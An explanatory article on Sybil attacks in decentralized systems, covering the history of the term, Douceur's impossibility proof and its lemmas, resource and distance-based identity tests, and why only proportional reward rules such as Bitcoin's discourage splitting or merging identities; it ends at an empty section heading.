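# Sybil attacks and the failure of per-identity limits in decentralized systems

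## Identities, entities and limits per identity

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities in a system that counts each identity as a separate participant. Suppose an online service allows 100 free requests per account, and one user opens fifty accounts. That user can send 5,000 free requests. The operator meant to limit each person's use, but the rule applies to each account, so the service's records show fifty customers within their allowance.

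*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the resources an attacker needs for extra identities, defines an identity as whatever a system recognizes as one participant, such as an account, a cryptographic key or a node in a network. It defines an entity as the party that controls one or more identities, and a resource as anything an entity uses to obtain or run an identity, or anything that determines how much influence the identity has. Here the fifty accounts are identities and the user is the entity. The resources are the email addresses, the internet connection, the computer and perhaps a phone number.

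The service can reliably see only the accounts. Each request arrives under an account name, but the operator can't tell from the request who sent it. The operator may also see traces of the resources behind the accounts, such as several accounts connecting from the same internet address. But Levine, Shields and Margolin point out in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* that common network equipment lets many users share one address. One person can also use several addresses. The number of identities can therefore differ from the number of entities, and the operator knows only the number of identities.

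A person can have more than one identity without attacking a system or harming anyone, such as a work account and a private account at the same email provider. Multiple identities can cause harm only if a rule relies on them being independent of each other, and systems that anyone can join tend to have such rules. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), which describes a prototype for democratic and decentralized systems, gives defenses the modest aim of ensuring that nobody can easily duplicate their participation.

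Splitting means dividing one entity's resources or activity among several identities, as the user with fifty accounts did. A rule is Sybil-proof if no entity gains by splitting. The cost per identity is what an entity spends to obtain and keep one more accepted identity. Merging is the reverse of splitting, when several entities pool their resources under one identity. An operator who counts accounts then undercounts people. Levine and colleagues mention friends who exchange iTunes passwords to share purchased music, and strangers who share registration passwords on the website BugMeNot.

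### Where the term comes from

The complaint predates the term "Sybil attack". Detweiler (1993), in *on the CYPHERPUNKS, PSEUDOSPOOFING, and POISON*, collected an argument from the Cypherpunks mailing list, whose members promoted cryptography as a protection for privacy. On 18 October 1993 Detweiler had coined "pseudospoofing" for misleading people into thinking that an identity is unique when it is not. The worry was that a few people posting under many ordinary-looking names could make a fringe opinion look like the majority's. Detweiler proposed that each member have at most one anonymous identity on the list, and that nobody post under several apparently real names.

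The messages were overwrought and most replies mocked them, but some objections were serious. Eric Hughes answered, "That which can never be enforced should not be prohibited," and added that multiple pseudonyms were one of the main goals of cypherpunk software. Timothy May disliked the idea of state-run registries of persons, though he planned to read about proposals for "is-a-person" credentials. Nick Szabo asked whether a forum was the same as a voting booth. He suggested measuring support by the effort people put into distinct, reputable posts, or by the code they wrote, so that the number of names would matter less. The disagreement has not changed much since. Counting people requires someone to check them, and many participants do not want to be checked.

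In *Accountability*, a chapter of a 2001 book on peer-to-peer systems (networks in which the users' own computers serve one another), Dingledine, Freedman and Molnar adopted the term "pseudospoofing" and credited Detweiler. They argued that the harm comes from acting under more than one name, and that a false name alone does no damage. If every pseudonym belonged to a distinct person, a system could track reputations without learning anyone's legal identity. But they thought that ensuring one pseudonym per person would be about as hard as asking everyone for legal identification.

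The attack got its present name from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a paper for the first International Workshop on Peer-to-Peer Systems in March 2002. Douceur thanked Brian Zill, a colleague at Microsoft Research, for suggesting the name, which refers to *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Douceur also proved that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Detweiler's posts contained no such proof. "Sybil attack" soon displaced the older word, although Levine and colleagues still searched for both terms when they sorted 90 papers on the subject by proposed defense.

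### Kinds of per-identity limit

A per-identity limit is a quota, vote, cap or rate limit that applies to each identity and not to the entity behind it. The main kinds are these:

- Quotas and rate limits: each account gets a fixed allowance of requests, storage or bandwidth, so more accounts mean a larger allowance.
- One person, one vote: each identity casts one ballot, so an entity with ten identities casts ten.
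- Quadratic funding: a matching fund raises each project's total to the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, which favors many small donors over one large donor, and a large donor can pose as many small ones.
- Caps on votes or stake: a company limits the votes of any one shareholder, or a network limits the rewards of any one pool of deposited tokens, and a holder above the cap can spread the excess over other names.
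- Replication across supposedly independent nodes: a system gives the same file or task to several computers on the assumption that they will not all fail or cheat together, and one entity may be running all of them.

Early web services ran into the first two. Dingledine and colleagues observe that a person could vote 10, 15 or 1,500 times in a web poll with compulsory registration by registering repeatedly. GeoCities, a free web host, had to guard against customers who signed up under six or seven names to get extra space. *The Sybil Attack in Sensor Networks* (Newsome, Shi and colleagues, 2004) examines the same problem in networks of small wireless devices that measure such things as pollution or traffic. Neighboring devices may divide a radio channel by giving each node a share of the transmission time, and a device that poses as several nodes collects several shares at the honest nodes'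 expense.

Newsome and colleagues also describe a case in which the identities never appear together. For example, a network might allow each node to flood it with a message once an hour but let new nodes join once a minute. An attacker who leaves and rejoins under a new name every minute can then flood the network up to sixty times an hour with only one identity active at a time. Levine and colleagues define the attack in terms of simultaneous identities, which is too narrow for quotas because an attacker can evade them just as well by using accounts one after another.

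Penalties are also limits per identity. A system that bans an identity after several offenses allows each identity a few offenses before the ban. An attacker with many identities can spread the offenses across them so that none reaches the threshold, or switch to another identity after a ban.

In replication, the attacker wants control rather than a bigger share. NIST (2023), the US standards institute, gives the usual condition for computers that must agree on something but can't rely on messages arriving within a known time. To survive *f* faulty participants, the system needs at least 3*f* + 1 participants in all. If one dishonest entity joins ten honest computers under four identities, there are 14 participants and the condition requires 13, so agreement is safe. With a fifth identity, there are 15 participants and the condition requires 16, so agreement is no longer guaranteed, even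 though only one dishonest entity has joined.

Economists who design auctions and voting rules also assume that identities are independent. According to *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025), the classical theory treats each reported identity as a distinct agent with its own interests, and defines fairness and incentives for each identity. An entity with several identities may therefore gain by lying about its preferences, even when there is a proof that no single identity can.

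### What "decentralized" means

A system is decentralized, as the term is used here, if no authority decides who may take part. The number of machines does not matter, since a company can run a centralized service on thousands of servers. NIST calls a system permissioned if every participant knows how many others there are and who they are, and permissionless if nodes come and go freely, do not know each other in advance, and may not know how many are taking part.

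NIST says that designers of permissioned networks need not worry about Sybil attacks, because the participants already know each other's identities. This is true as long as whoever admitted the participants checked for common control. Otherwise, two member companies with the same owner would pass as two independent participants.

Some systems also rely on a central authority without appearing to. Douceur's example is CFS, a cooperative storage system that identified each node partly by its internet address. Addresses are hard to acquire in large numbers only because central bodies allocate them, so CFS depended on ICANN, which coordinates the allocation. A privacy feature proposed for IPv6, the newer internet protocol, would have removed much of that protection, although it was designed without CFS in mind.

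The service with 100 free requests was centralized, since it had a single owner, but it had the same problem as a peer-to-peer network. The owner could in principle inspect every applicant, but chose not to by offering open sign-up. The owner can still compare accounts later, delete suspicious ones, or start asking for a phone number. A decentralized network has nobody who can do this, so its rules have to work with whatever identities join.

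### Keys, hashes and blockchains

In most decentralized systems, an identity is a cryptographic key. A user's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that the user keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. The private key produces digital signatures, which anyone with the public key can check. Many systems shorten the public key with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from the string or find two inputs that produce the same string.

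A signature shows that a message came from a holder of a particular private key, and the signatures on two messages can show that the same key signed both. They don't show whether two different keys belong to different holders. Generating a key pair takes very little computation and nobody's permission, so one person can have as many as they like.

A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, which add entries in batches called blocks. Each block contains a hash of the one before it, so a change to an old entry would no longer match the hashes in later blocks. If every key had an equal chance of adding the next block, whoever generated the most keys would control the ledger. Permissionless blockchains therefore tie influence to a scarce resource, which is computation under proof of work and tokens locked up as a deposit under proof of stake. In NIST's example, a participant with 20%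 of the network's computing power should have a 20% chance of adding each block.

### Invented, stolen and lent identities

The user with fifty accounts could have obtained them in three ways, and a defense that stops one may do nothing against the others.

The simplest way to get many identities is to invent them, for example by making up fifty names and fifty email addresses. Newsome and colleagues call such identities fabricated. In their extreme case, a network identifies each node by a 32-bit number, and the attacker just picks more numbers. The operator can make fabrication harder by requiring a phone number, a deposit or a solved puzzle for each identity. A fixed list of valid identities prevents it entirely.

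If inventing identities is impossible or too expensive, an attacker can steal them, for instance by buying leaked passwords to fifty existing accounts. An entry fee does little to prevent this because the victims have already paid it. To stop the attacker, someone has to notice the theft and cancel the identity, and Newsome and colleagues warn that nobody may notice if the attacker has disabled the device that owned it. Levine and colleagues treat the use of one stolen credential as impersonation, a separate problem from a Sybil attack. Theft becomes a Sybil attack when one entity runs several identities that the system takes for independent participants.

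Lent identities are harder to deal with. Fifty real people might each open one account and let the same user run it, as a favor or for money. A person who holds an account, a credential or a block of shares on someone else's behalf is a nominee. Each nominee is a real person with only one account, so a check for real and unique people lets all fifty through, and no victim complains. Dingledine and colleagues found a market of this kind in the online game *Ultima Online*, whose players sold their characters on eBay. The buyer got the password and the reputation that the seller had built over many hours, and the other players could not tell that the character had changed hands.

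Two possible remedies for password selling both have drawbacks. The first is to build something valuable into the password, such as the owner's credit card number, so that handing it over is dangerous. An accidental leak then exposes the card as well as the account. The second is to make passwords expire and require the original applicant to prove who they are before getting a new one. This does not prevent a sale, since the seller only has to stay available for renewals.

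Lending identities also blurs the definition of a Sybil attack. Fifty people who vote as a friend suggests are still fifty entities, so there is no Sybil attack, but if they give the friend their passwords, one entity controls all fifty identities. Nominees who keep their passwords but follow instructions for a fee are somewhere between the two. The operator sees the same fifty votes in every case.

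Newsome and colleagues consider an attacker who captures one sensor and clones it onto many devices, all using the original's identity. They do not count this as a Sybil attack because each device has only one identity, and they think a register of where each identity is located would expose the cloning fairly easily. The same distinction applies to AI agents, which are AI models running with tools and permissions to act. A hundred copies of an agent behind one account share one allowance. If the agent's principal, the person or organization it acts for, opens an account for each copy, a single entity has a hundred allowances.

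## Why an open network cannot tell one participant from many

Douceur's 2002 proof uses a simple network model in which each entity has one connection to a shared cloud, and any message it sends reaches all the others. Correct entities follow the protocol and present one identity each. Faulty entities can do anything their resources allow, including presenting counterfeit identities. An identity could be the hash of a public key, which prevents one entity from using another's. One correct entity, the tester, has to decide which identities to accept, ideally all the legitimate ones and none of the counterfeits.

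The model leaves out direct links between entities. A cable from one machine to another shows that a particular machine is at the far end, so whoever laid the cable has in effect identified that machine.

Most of the model's assumptions help the defender. Every message from a correct entity arrives within a bounded time, nobody can block the network by flooding it, and no entity has enough computing power to break the cryptography. Real networks are worse on all these counts except perhaps the last, so a defender who can't tell entities apart in the model has little hope of doing so in practice.

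Without an authority, a participant testing an identity can either check it directly or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for it. Douceur proved two lemmas about each method.

### Testing resources

Two entities can show a third that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. The tester can therefore require each identity to prove that it has a certain amount of some resource. That amount can't exceed what the weakest honest machine has, or the test would shut that machine out. An entity with 50 times the minimum can then present 50 identities (Douceur's first lemma), because 50 minimal machines must be able to present 50 identities, and one owner with the same total resources can do whatever they can.

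That figure is the least such an attacker can get. To stop the attacker from getting more, Douceur described three tests that could work at least in theory:

- Communication: the tester broadcasts a request for identities and accepts only the replies that arrive within a set time. An entity with a slow connection can send only so many.
- Storage: the tester sends each identity a large amount of unique data that nobody can compress. It keeps small excerpts and later checks that the identity still has the matching passages.
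- Computation: the tester sends each identity a random number *y*. The identity must find an *x* and a *z* such that the hash of *x*, *y* and *z* strung together ends in *n* zeros in binary. The solver has to try one candidate after another, and each extra zero doubles the expected work, but the tester can check the answer with a single hash.

The second lemma is that the tester must examine all identities at the same time. Otherwise an entity can pass with one identity, free the resource and pass again with the next. If a puzzle takes a minimally capable machine one minute, that machine can collect 1,440 identities a day, with no limit on the eventual total. Simultaneous testing is awkward for a network that people join at different times, because testing a newcomer would mean retesting every existing member at the same time.

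Douceur found a way around the problem for storage only, because disk space holding one identity's data can't hold another's, whereas a processor can solve one identity's puzzle and then the next. The tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the data and drop any identity that fails, eventually catching an attacker who deleted old data to make room for a new identity. The drawback is that the data must fill most of an honest participant's disk, since a machine that needed only a tenth of its disk for each identity could pass as ten. Douceur suggested using data that is worth storing anyway, encrypted with a different key for each identity so that no two copies match.

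Günther and Pietrzak (2025) revived the storage test for distributed hash tables, which are directories that many computers maintain jointly. Honest nodes set aside part of their disk space, and an attacker must supply a constant fraction of all the disk space contributed to control a constant fraction of the nodes. Periodic puzzles would work badly there. Honest nodes don't need much computing power, so the puzzles would have to be easy, and an attacker with even moderately powerful hardware could keep many Sybil nodes running.

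A continuous storage test limits how many identities an attacker can hold at once, but an attacker who buys enough disks for 50 identities can use them for years without buying more. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) classes storage as a reusable resource for this reason. In the blockchain model of *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023), computing power used for one query can't be used for another at the same time, but the same stored tables can be used to answer several. A storage test therefore has to give every identity different data, as Douceur's does, or an attacker could pass the test for all of them with one disk.

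### Relying on vouchers

In a large network, the tester can't examine every identity. It might instead accept any identity that *q* already accepted identities vouch for, much as users of the encryption program PGP vouch for one another's keys.

Suppose *q*, the number of vouchers an identity needs, is ten. Ten faulty entities can each get one identity accepted in the ordinary way, and those ten identities can then vouch for any number of counterfeits. By the third lemma, a smaller group can do the same if its combined resources at least equal those of *q* minimal machines plus one more for each member. Three attackers with the resources of 13 minimal machines can therefore supply the ten vouchers. The extra machine per member allows for rounding down, since an entity with 4.9 times the minimum resources can present only four identities.

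The fourth lemma applies even to a single attacker with minimal resources. Suppose that 10,000 correct entities test newcomers at times of their own choosing, and that the network accepts any identity that ten of them vouch for. The attacker can divide the 10,000 into 1,000 groups of ten, present one identity to the first group, wait for the test to end, and then present a new identity to the next group. After 1,000 rounds, each of 1,000 identities has passed the tests of ten honest entities, which truthfully vouch for it, so the whole network accepts it.

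Requiring more vouchers for each identity reduces the attacker's identities only slowly. If the network requires 100 vouchers, the attacker still gets 100 identities. To limit the attacker to one, the network would have to require vouchers from more than half of its correct members.

Alternatively, all correct entities can test at the same time, but an honest newcomer must then satisfy thousands of testers at once. Whether it can do so depends on the resource being tested. In Douceur's model, one broadcast reply answers every communication test, although this is harder in real networks. For puzzles, the newcomer can join all the random numbers it has received into one string and search for an ending that gives the whole string a suitable hash. Douceur let the solver choose what comes before and after a tester's number, *y*, so that each tester can find its own number somewhere in the string.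 An attacker might use one such string for several identities, but a tester can detect this by comparing the solutions.

Storage is harder, because every bit kept for one tester is unavailable to the others. So storage, the only resource a tester can check continuously, may be useless for vouching.

### How much protection is left

Designers of redundant systems usually guarantee that the system works as long as no more than a fraction *f* of the identities are faulty. Douceur pointed out that if each faulty entity can present *g* identities, the system tolerates only a fraction *f*/*g* of its entities being faulty. A network that tolerates one third of its identities being faulty can therefore tolerate one faulty entity in 150 if *g* is 50, and one in 3,000 if *g* is 1,000. The formula somewhat understates the tolerance, because counterfeit identities also increase the total number of identities.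 For 10,000 entities and *g* = 50, it allows 66 faulty entities, while an exact count allows 99.

Douceur accepted that some systems could tolerate this. But a system can validate identities without an authority only if all entities have nearly identical resources, they test all identities simultaneously across the whole system, and the number of vouchers required for an identity exceeds the number of failures in the system. For large networks, Douceur called these conditions "neither justifiable as assumptions nor practically realizable as system requirements."

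The assumption of equal resources has become the least realistic, at least for hash puzzles. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) estimate that a graphics card computes hashes about 3,500 times as fast as one ordinary processor core, and a specialized mining machine about 65 million times as fast. They propose replacing the puzzles with a calculation whose steps must be done in order, so that extra processors can't speed it up. The fastest known processor is then only 2 to 8 times as fast as an ordinary one, depending on the reference machine. They assume a ratio of about 28 for a hypothetical purpose-built chip, but don't present it as an upper limit.

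Simultaneous testing looks less impractical than it did in 2002. Maleki and colleagues propose a scheme in which a public service publishes a new random value at the start of each period. Each identity has to combine the value with its own key, do the calculation and submit the answer by a shared deadline. If separate deadlines were spread over an hour, one processor could serve several hundred times as many identities. For the shared deadline to work, participants must trust that the random value is unpredictable and that a public log never backdates an answer.

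In a worked example with 10,000 honest participants who have one device each, an attacker facing hash puzzles could hold 26% of the active identities with one graphics card and 78% with ten. With the sequential calculation, the attacker could hold 6.5% with 100 processor cores and 41% with 1,000. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who can rent 1,000 cores for a few seconds still has thousands of identities, and the scheme provides no way to tell that they belong together.

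### Authorities in the background

Douceur's proof doesn't apply when an authority vouches for identities, as happens in many systems. The authority may be explicit, like the company VeriSign, which issued digital certificates when Douceur wrote. It may also be hidden in something the designers took for granted, such as the internet addresses used by the storage system CFS. Douceur also cites SFS, a network file system that puts a machine's domain name in its file names and so depends on the bodies that manage domain names. Another of his examples, EMBASSY, ties each machine to a key built into its hardware and so depends on the company Wave Systems. Levine and colleagues add that a key in a device does not stop anyone from buying several devices.

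Relying on a hidden authority is dangerous because someone may change it for unrelated reasons. Douceur's example, the privacy feature proposed for IPv6, has since become an internet standard. Under the current version, *RFC 8981* by Gont, Krishnan and colleagues, a computer generates random temporary addresses and typically replaces them after hours or days. This is meant to make it difficult for outsiders to tell whether two addresses belong to the same machine, which a system like CFS needs to know. Douceur's warning has come only partly true, because the computer randomizes only the last part of the address. The first part, the network prefix, still identifies the site. An operator could count prefixes instead, but would then treat a whole household as one participant.

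An explicit authority has to count the participants itself. Levine and colleagues observe that Douceur offered no method for ensuring that each entity gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is expensive at scale, and also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities. A later survey, *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013), describes attempts to share this work, in which existing members, "*supposedly* honest peers" (italics in the original), use cryptography to certify newcomers together. Such a scheme still needs a first group of members that somebody knows to be distinct. If one attacker supplied enough of them, they could certify any number of counterfeit identities, as in the third lemma.

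### What the proof leaves possible

Douceur showed that a defender cannot be certain that two identities belong to different entities. But a defender can still make extra identities take more resources to create. Levine and colleagues found that researchers who proposed resource tests after Douceur's paper generally hoped to discourage attacks rather than prevent them. How well these tests deter an attacker depends on how many identities the attack requires. Someone who wants to outvote 10,000 people needs thousands of identities, so requiring modest resources for each may deter them. The same requirement would do less to deter an attack on the anonymity network Tor, cited by Levine and colleagues, that needs only two.

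A system that lets people create identities without spending any resources can't even reach agreement. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove this with an example with 100 players, each of whom starts with a 0 or a 1. All honest players must finish with the same answer, and if everyone started with the same number, the answer must be that number.

Suppose first that everyone starts with 0, but one faulty player invents 99 others who appear to have started with 1. The 99 honest players must answer 0. Now suppose that one honest player, Ann, starts with 0 and the other 98 honest players start with 1. The faulty player invents 98 players with a 0 and one with a 1. Ann again sees 99 identities of each kind, behaving as before, so she answers 0, and the other honest players must do the same. Finally, suppose that everyone starts with 1, but Ann is also faulty and acts as if she had started with 0. The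 98 honest players should answer 1, but they see the same messages as when Ann was honest, so they answer 0 and the protocol fails.

Two faulty players in 100 are enough to make agreement impossible, and in larger networks an even smaller fraction will do. This holds whatever cryptography the protocol uses, even if all messages arrive on time. It also holds if everyone knows who the players are but nobody knows which identities belong to whom. By contrast, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden cite an earlier result that agreement is possible among an unknown set of players if each has exactly one identity, fewer than a third are faulty and messages arrive on time. The obstacle is therefore the unlimited supply of identities. If messages arrive on time, a protocol that ties influence to a scarce resource can reach agreement with high probability as long as the attacker has less than half of that resource.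 The protocol doesn't have to find out how many participants there are.

### Using distance as evidence

Bazzi and Konjevod, in *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, also relaxed Douceur's model by giving entities a location. Real machines have one, and messages take longer to travel farther. A machine can delay its reply to appear more distant than it is, but it can't appear closer, because it can't reply before the question arrives. The question contains a random string so that the machine can't guess it and reply early.

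If two honest machines, A and B, are 2,000 kilometers apart and a single attacker is 600 kilometers from A, the attacker is at least 1,400 kilometers from B. None of its identities can then prove that it is within 1,000 kilometers of B, no matter how many the attacker creates or how much computing power it has. A user can store a file with ten identities provably within 1,000 kilometers of A and ten provably within 1,000 kilometers of B. At least ten different entities then hold the file, although the user doesn't know which group is reliable. Bazzi and Konjevod call this a group-distinctness test. It gives a minimum number of distinct entities in a group, which is enough for redundant storage, without determining whether any particular two are distinct.

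Bazzi and Konjevod extend their distance-based method to attackers who work together. In one version, three honest machines measure their distance to everyone inside the triangle they form, and they can limit how far their messages reach without revealing the limit. Then *k* colluding entities can pretend to be in at most *k*² places. If 100 identities appear in 100 different places and there are five faulty entities, at least 75 of the identities are honest. Bazzi and Konjevod also show that Douceur's fourth lemma does not hold when distance is taken into account, because accepted members can safely help to admit new ones without testing them all at the same time.

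The method has practical limits, several of which the paper acknowledges. Someone has to establish the first measuring machines, through resource tests or a central authority. Computers on the same local network look like one location. A corrupt machine that relays messages can distort the measured distances, and the paper offers no fully satisfactory solution. The method also defines an entity as a machine at one fixed point, so if an attacker rents machines in twenty cities, the test will correctly find twenty distinct machines but won't detect that one person controls them all.

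## Which rules reward splitting into several identities

A system that can't tell which identities belong to the same participant can still use a rule under which splitting doesn't change the participant's total. Whether splitting matters depends on how the amount the rule gives each identity varies with that identity's holdings.

Let *x* be the amount of some resource that an identity holds, such as computing power, tokens or money, and let *f*(*x*) be what the rule gives it. An entity that holds *x* under one identity gets *f*(*x*). If it divides the holding equally among *n* identities, it gets *n* × *f*(*x*/*n*). Splitting pays when *n* × *f*(*x*/*n*) is greater than *f*(*x*). When it is smaller, *n* entities holding *x*/*n* each would gain by merging. Here is what an entity with 100 units gets under five rules:

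| Rule | One identity | Ten identities with 10 units each | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, *f*(*x*) = *x* | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| Square root, *f*(*x*) = √*x* | 10 | 31.6 | Splitting |
| Square, *f*(*x*) = *x*² | 10,000 | 1,000 | Merging |
| Cap of 20, *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 20) | 20 | 100 | Splitting |
| Flat allowance of 20 | 20 | 200 | Splitting |

An entity that divides its holding into parts *a* and *b*, equal or not, gains by splitting if *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) is greater than *f*(*a* + *b*), and by merging them again if it is smaller. To rule out both gains, *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) = *f*(*a* + *b*) must hold for every *a* and *b*. An identity with 10 units must then get ten times as much as one with 1 unit, an identity with half a unit must get half as much, and so on for every fraction. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) notes that a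 function that satisfies this equation and is bounded on some interval must be linear. So entities never gain by splitting or merging only under rules that give every identity the same amount per unit.

### Caps and flat allowances

Under a cap, *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, *L*), where *L* is the most that one identity can get. If *L* is 100, a holder of 1,000 units gets 100 with one identity and 1,000 by splitting the units equally among ten. An eleventh identity would add nothing, because the holder has no more units to put under it.

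Suppose each unit is worth *v* to the holder, each identity costs *c*, and the cap is *L* units per identity. An extra identity that the holder can fill to the cap brings in *vL*, so it is profitable when *c* is less than *vL*. If *v* is 50 cents and *L* is 100, the break-even cost is $50. If an identity costs $20, the holder of 1,000 units gains $30 on each of nine extra identities, or $270 in all. A holder of 1,030 units would not add an eleventh identity, because the last 30 units are worth only $15.

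If the operator charged $60 per identity to protect the cap, nobody would want even one, because the first identity is also worth only $50. If all units are worth the same and all identities cost the same, any price high enough to deter a second identity also deters the first. A cost per identity can protect a cap only if extra identities cost more than the first, or if users value additional units less. For example, requiring a phone number makes extra identities cost more, because most people already have one number but would have to pay for another. And if the first 100 units are worth $50 to a user and the next 100 only $10, any price between $10 and $50 leaves that user with one identity.

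A flat allowance, such as free requests per account or one vote per person, gives every identity the same amount *A*, regardless of its holdings. An entity with *k* identities gains *k*(*vA* − *c*), where *v* is the value of each unit of the allowance and *c* is the cost of each identity. Only *c* limits how many identities the entity can use, because its holdings don't affect the allowance. If *c* is constant and less than *vA*, each additional identity adds the same net gain.

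*Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) contains a similar result for a market in which large purchases cost more per unit. Because this market charges participants instead of paying them, a rule that rises faster than the quantity rewards splitting. Suppose an identity pays *x*² dollars for *x* units, and each unit is worth $6 to the buyer. The buyer's best purchase is 3 units, which cost $9 and are worth $18, for a gain of $9. Each extra identity can make the same purchase, so the buyer gains from adding identities without limit if each costs less than $9 to create, and adds none if each costs more. The paper proves that, with a fixed cost per identity, a rational agent creates either no fake identities or an unbounded number.

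Assuming a constant cost per identity is a simplification. The same paper suggests that later fake identities may be easier to create than the first, and Maleki and colleagues also treat the cost of an additional identity as variable.

### Sharing a fixed reward

When identities share a fixed sum, a participant who splits takes money from the others, and each extra identity brings in less than the one before. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives an example in which a reward of 10 is divided equally among all identities and each identity costs 0.1. After costs, a player facing three other identities earns 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. Extending the calculation shows that the player earns the most, about 6.8, with 14 identities. If identities were free, there would be no best number because each additional one would increase the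 player's earnings.

The other players can do the same. If the three other identities belong to three different players and all four players respond to one another, they can end up with 19 identities each. Each player still gets a quarter of the reward but has spent 1.9 on identities, which leaves 0.6 instead of the 2.4 each would have earned with one identity.

*Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) describes a similar escalation in networks whose users pay one another for services in an internal currency. Extra identities improve a user's chance of being picked for paid work, so as more users create them, the rest get less work and have more reason to do the same. But the paper finds that a modest cost per identity will often prevent this. If the designers choose the amount of currency well, few users are short of work, so an extra identity is worth little.

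### The theorem on block rewards

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked which rules could divide a fixed reward without encouraging either splitting or merging. Their setting is a proof-of-work blockchain, whose participants, called miners, compete for a reward for each new block. A rule takes the list of miners' public keys, with the computing power behind each, and assigns each key an expected share of the reward. They set out these requirements, or axioms:

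- Non-negativity: miners never have to pay the system.
- Symmetry: shares depend on computing power and not on which key a miner uses.
- Budget balance: the shares add up to the whole reward.
- Sybil-proofness: a miner never gets more in total by dividing its power among several keys.
- Collusion-proofness: if miners pool their power under one key and divide the proceeds in proportion to what each put in, they can't all come out ahead.

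Chen and colleagues proved that if miners are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average reward, the proportional rule is the only one that satisfies all five. Bitcoin uses this rule as a lottery weighted by computing power.

The proof builds up from the smallest miners. Suppose the network has 12 units of power. If twelve miners have one unit each, symmetry and budget balance give each 1/12. Now suppose one miner has 3 units and nine others have one each. If the large miner got less than 3/12, it would split into three keys, which returns the network to the first case and earns 3/12. If it got more than 3/12, three small miners in the first case would merge. It must therefore get exactly 3/12, and the nine others must share the rest equally, at 1/12 each. The same argument covers a network with two large miners, then three, and so on.

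Other rules each break at least one axiom. Under the square-root rule, miners share the reward in proportion to the square roots of their power. Two miners with 9 units each would split the reward equally. If one of them divides its power among nine keys with one unit each, those keys have a combined weight of 9 against the other miner's 3, so that miner's share rises from a half to three quarters.

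Under the squares rule, miners share the reward in proportion to the squares of their power, so splitting loses money, but miners can gain by merging. Suppose three miners with one unit of power each face a fourth with three units. The three have a combined weight of 3 against the fourth's 9, so together they get a quarter of the reward. If they merge, their weight rises to 9 and their share to a half.

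*FairWave* (2026), a consensus protocol design, includes a milder version of the squares rule. Part of a participant's chance of selection grows with its stake raised to the power 3/2. In the paper's example, an attacker who splits into 100 identities loses 30% of its selection weight. By the same formula, two participants who each hold a tenth of the stake would increase their combined weight by about 6% if they merged.

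Roughgarden, in a 2020 talk also titled *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, used two cruder rules to motivate the axioms. Giving every key an equal chance of winning the reward encourages miners to split. Giving the whole reward to the most powerful miner removes any reason to split, but encourages miners to form one pool with more than half the power. Roughgarden compared the result to Arrow's theorem on voting. People still hold elections despite that theorem, and a designer can still choose rewards that aren't proportional, but has to decide which axiom to give up.

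Bitcoin's lottery automatically produces proportional rewards, but a protocol could implement the other rules too. It could collect thousands of solutions to an easier puzzle during each block, use them to estimate each miner's power, and pay miners according to any continuous rule.

Letting the protocol keep part of the reward adds little freedom. Chen and colleagues found that, under a slightly stronger ban on collusion, the protocol can only scale all the proportional shares by a common factor that depends on the network's total power. For example, it could pay out half the reward while total power is below some threshold and the whole reward above it. The factor can't fall as total power rises, because a miner might then earn more by switching off some machines.

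Leshno and Strack (2020) independently reached much the same result from three axioms: anonymous miners, no incentive to consolidate and no incentive to use fake identities. They concluded that any other reward scheme must give up some decentralization.

Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, trace the question of which rules reward splitting to a 1982 paper by O'Neill on dividing an estate that is too small to pay every claim. O'Neill proved that, under some standard conditions, only the proportional rule prevents claimants from changing their total award by pooling claims or by splitting one claim among new claimants, who might be fictitious.

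Bankruptcy theory also has a capped rule, which pays each claimant the smaller of their claim and a common cap, set so that the payments use up the estate. Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, works through an estate of 2 with two claims of 2, where each claimant gets 1. If one claimant splits into two claimants with claims of 1 each, the cap falls to 2/3. The two new claimants together get 4/3, and the claimant who did not split gets 2/3.

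Some rules prevent gains from merging in some cases and gains from splitting in others. Zumer and colleagues report that under the Talmud rule, an ancient method of dividing estates, claimants cannot gain by merging when the estate is less than half of total claims, and cannot gain by splitting when it is more than half. At exactly half, they cannot gain by doing either.

### Miners who dislike risk

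Most Bitcoin miners belong to pools, although the theorem suggests they have no reason to join one. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to risk aversion. A small miner working alone might wait twenty years for a first reward, while a pool pays its members small amounts regularly.

Suppose two miners each have a 10% chance of winning $100, and each one's utility from an amount of money is its square root. Working separately, each has an expected utility of 0.1 × √100 = 1. If they pool their mining power and split the reward equally, each has a 20% chance of receiving $50, and expected utility rises to 0.2 × √50, or about 1.41.

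No other lottery solves this. Under a Sybil-proof rule, two equal miners who merge must have at least as high a chance of winning as their combined chance before, because otherwise a single miner with their combined power would gain by splitting in two. Merging therefore loses them nothing on average and makes their income steadier. Chen and colleagues proved that if miners are risk-averse and each block's reward goes to a single winner, the only symmetric rule that prevents both splitting and collusion is one that never pays anything.

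They propose dividing every reward among the miners in proportion to their mining power, instead of holding a lottery for it. A miner with 30% of the power then receives 30% of each reward and doesn't need a pool to reduce risk. The protocol can still choose at random who adds the next block. Miners would still have other motives for pooling, such as saving the cost of running a full node, a computer that checks the whole blockchain.

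### What the theorem does not cover

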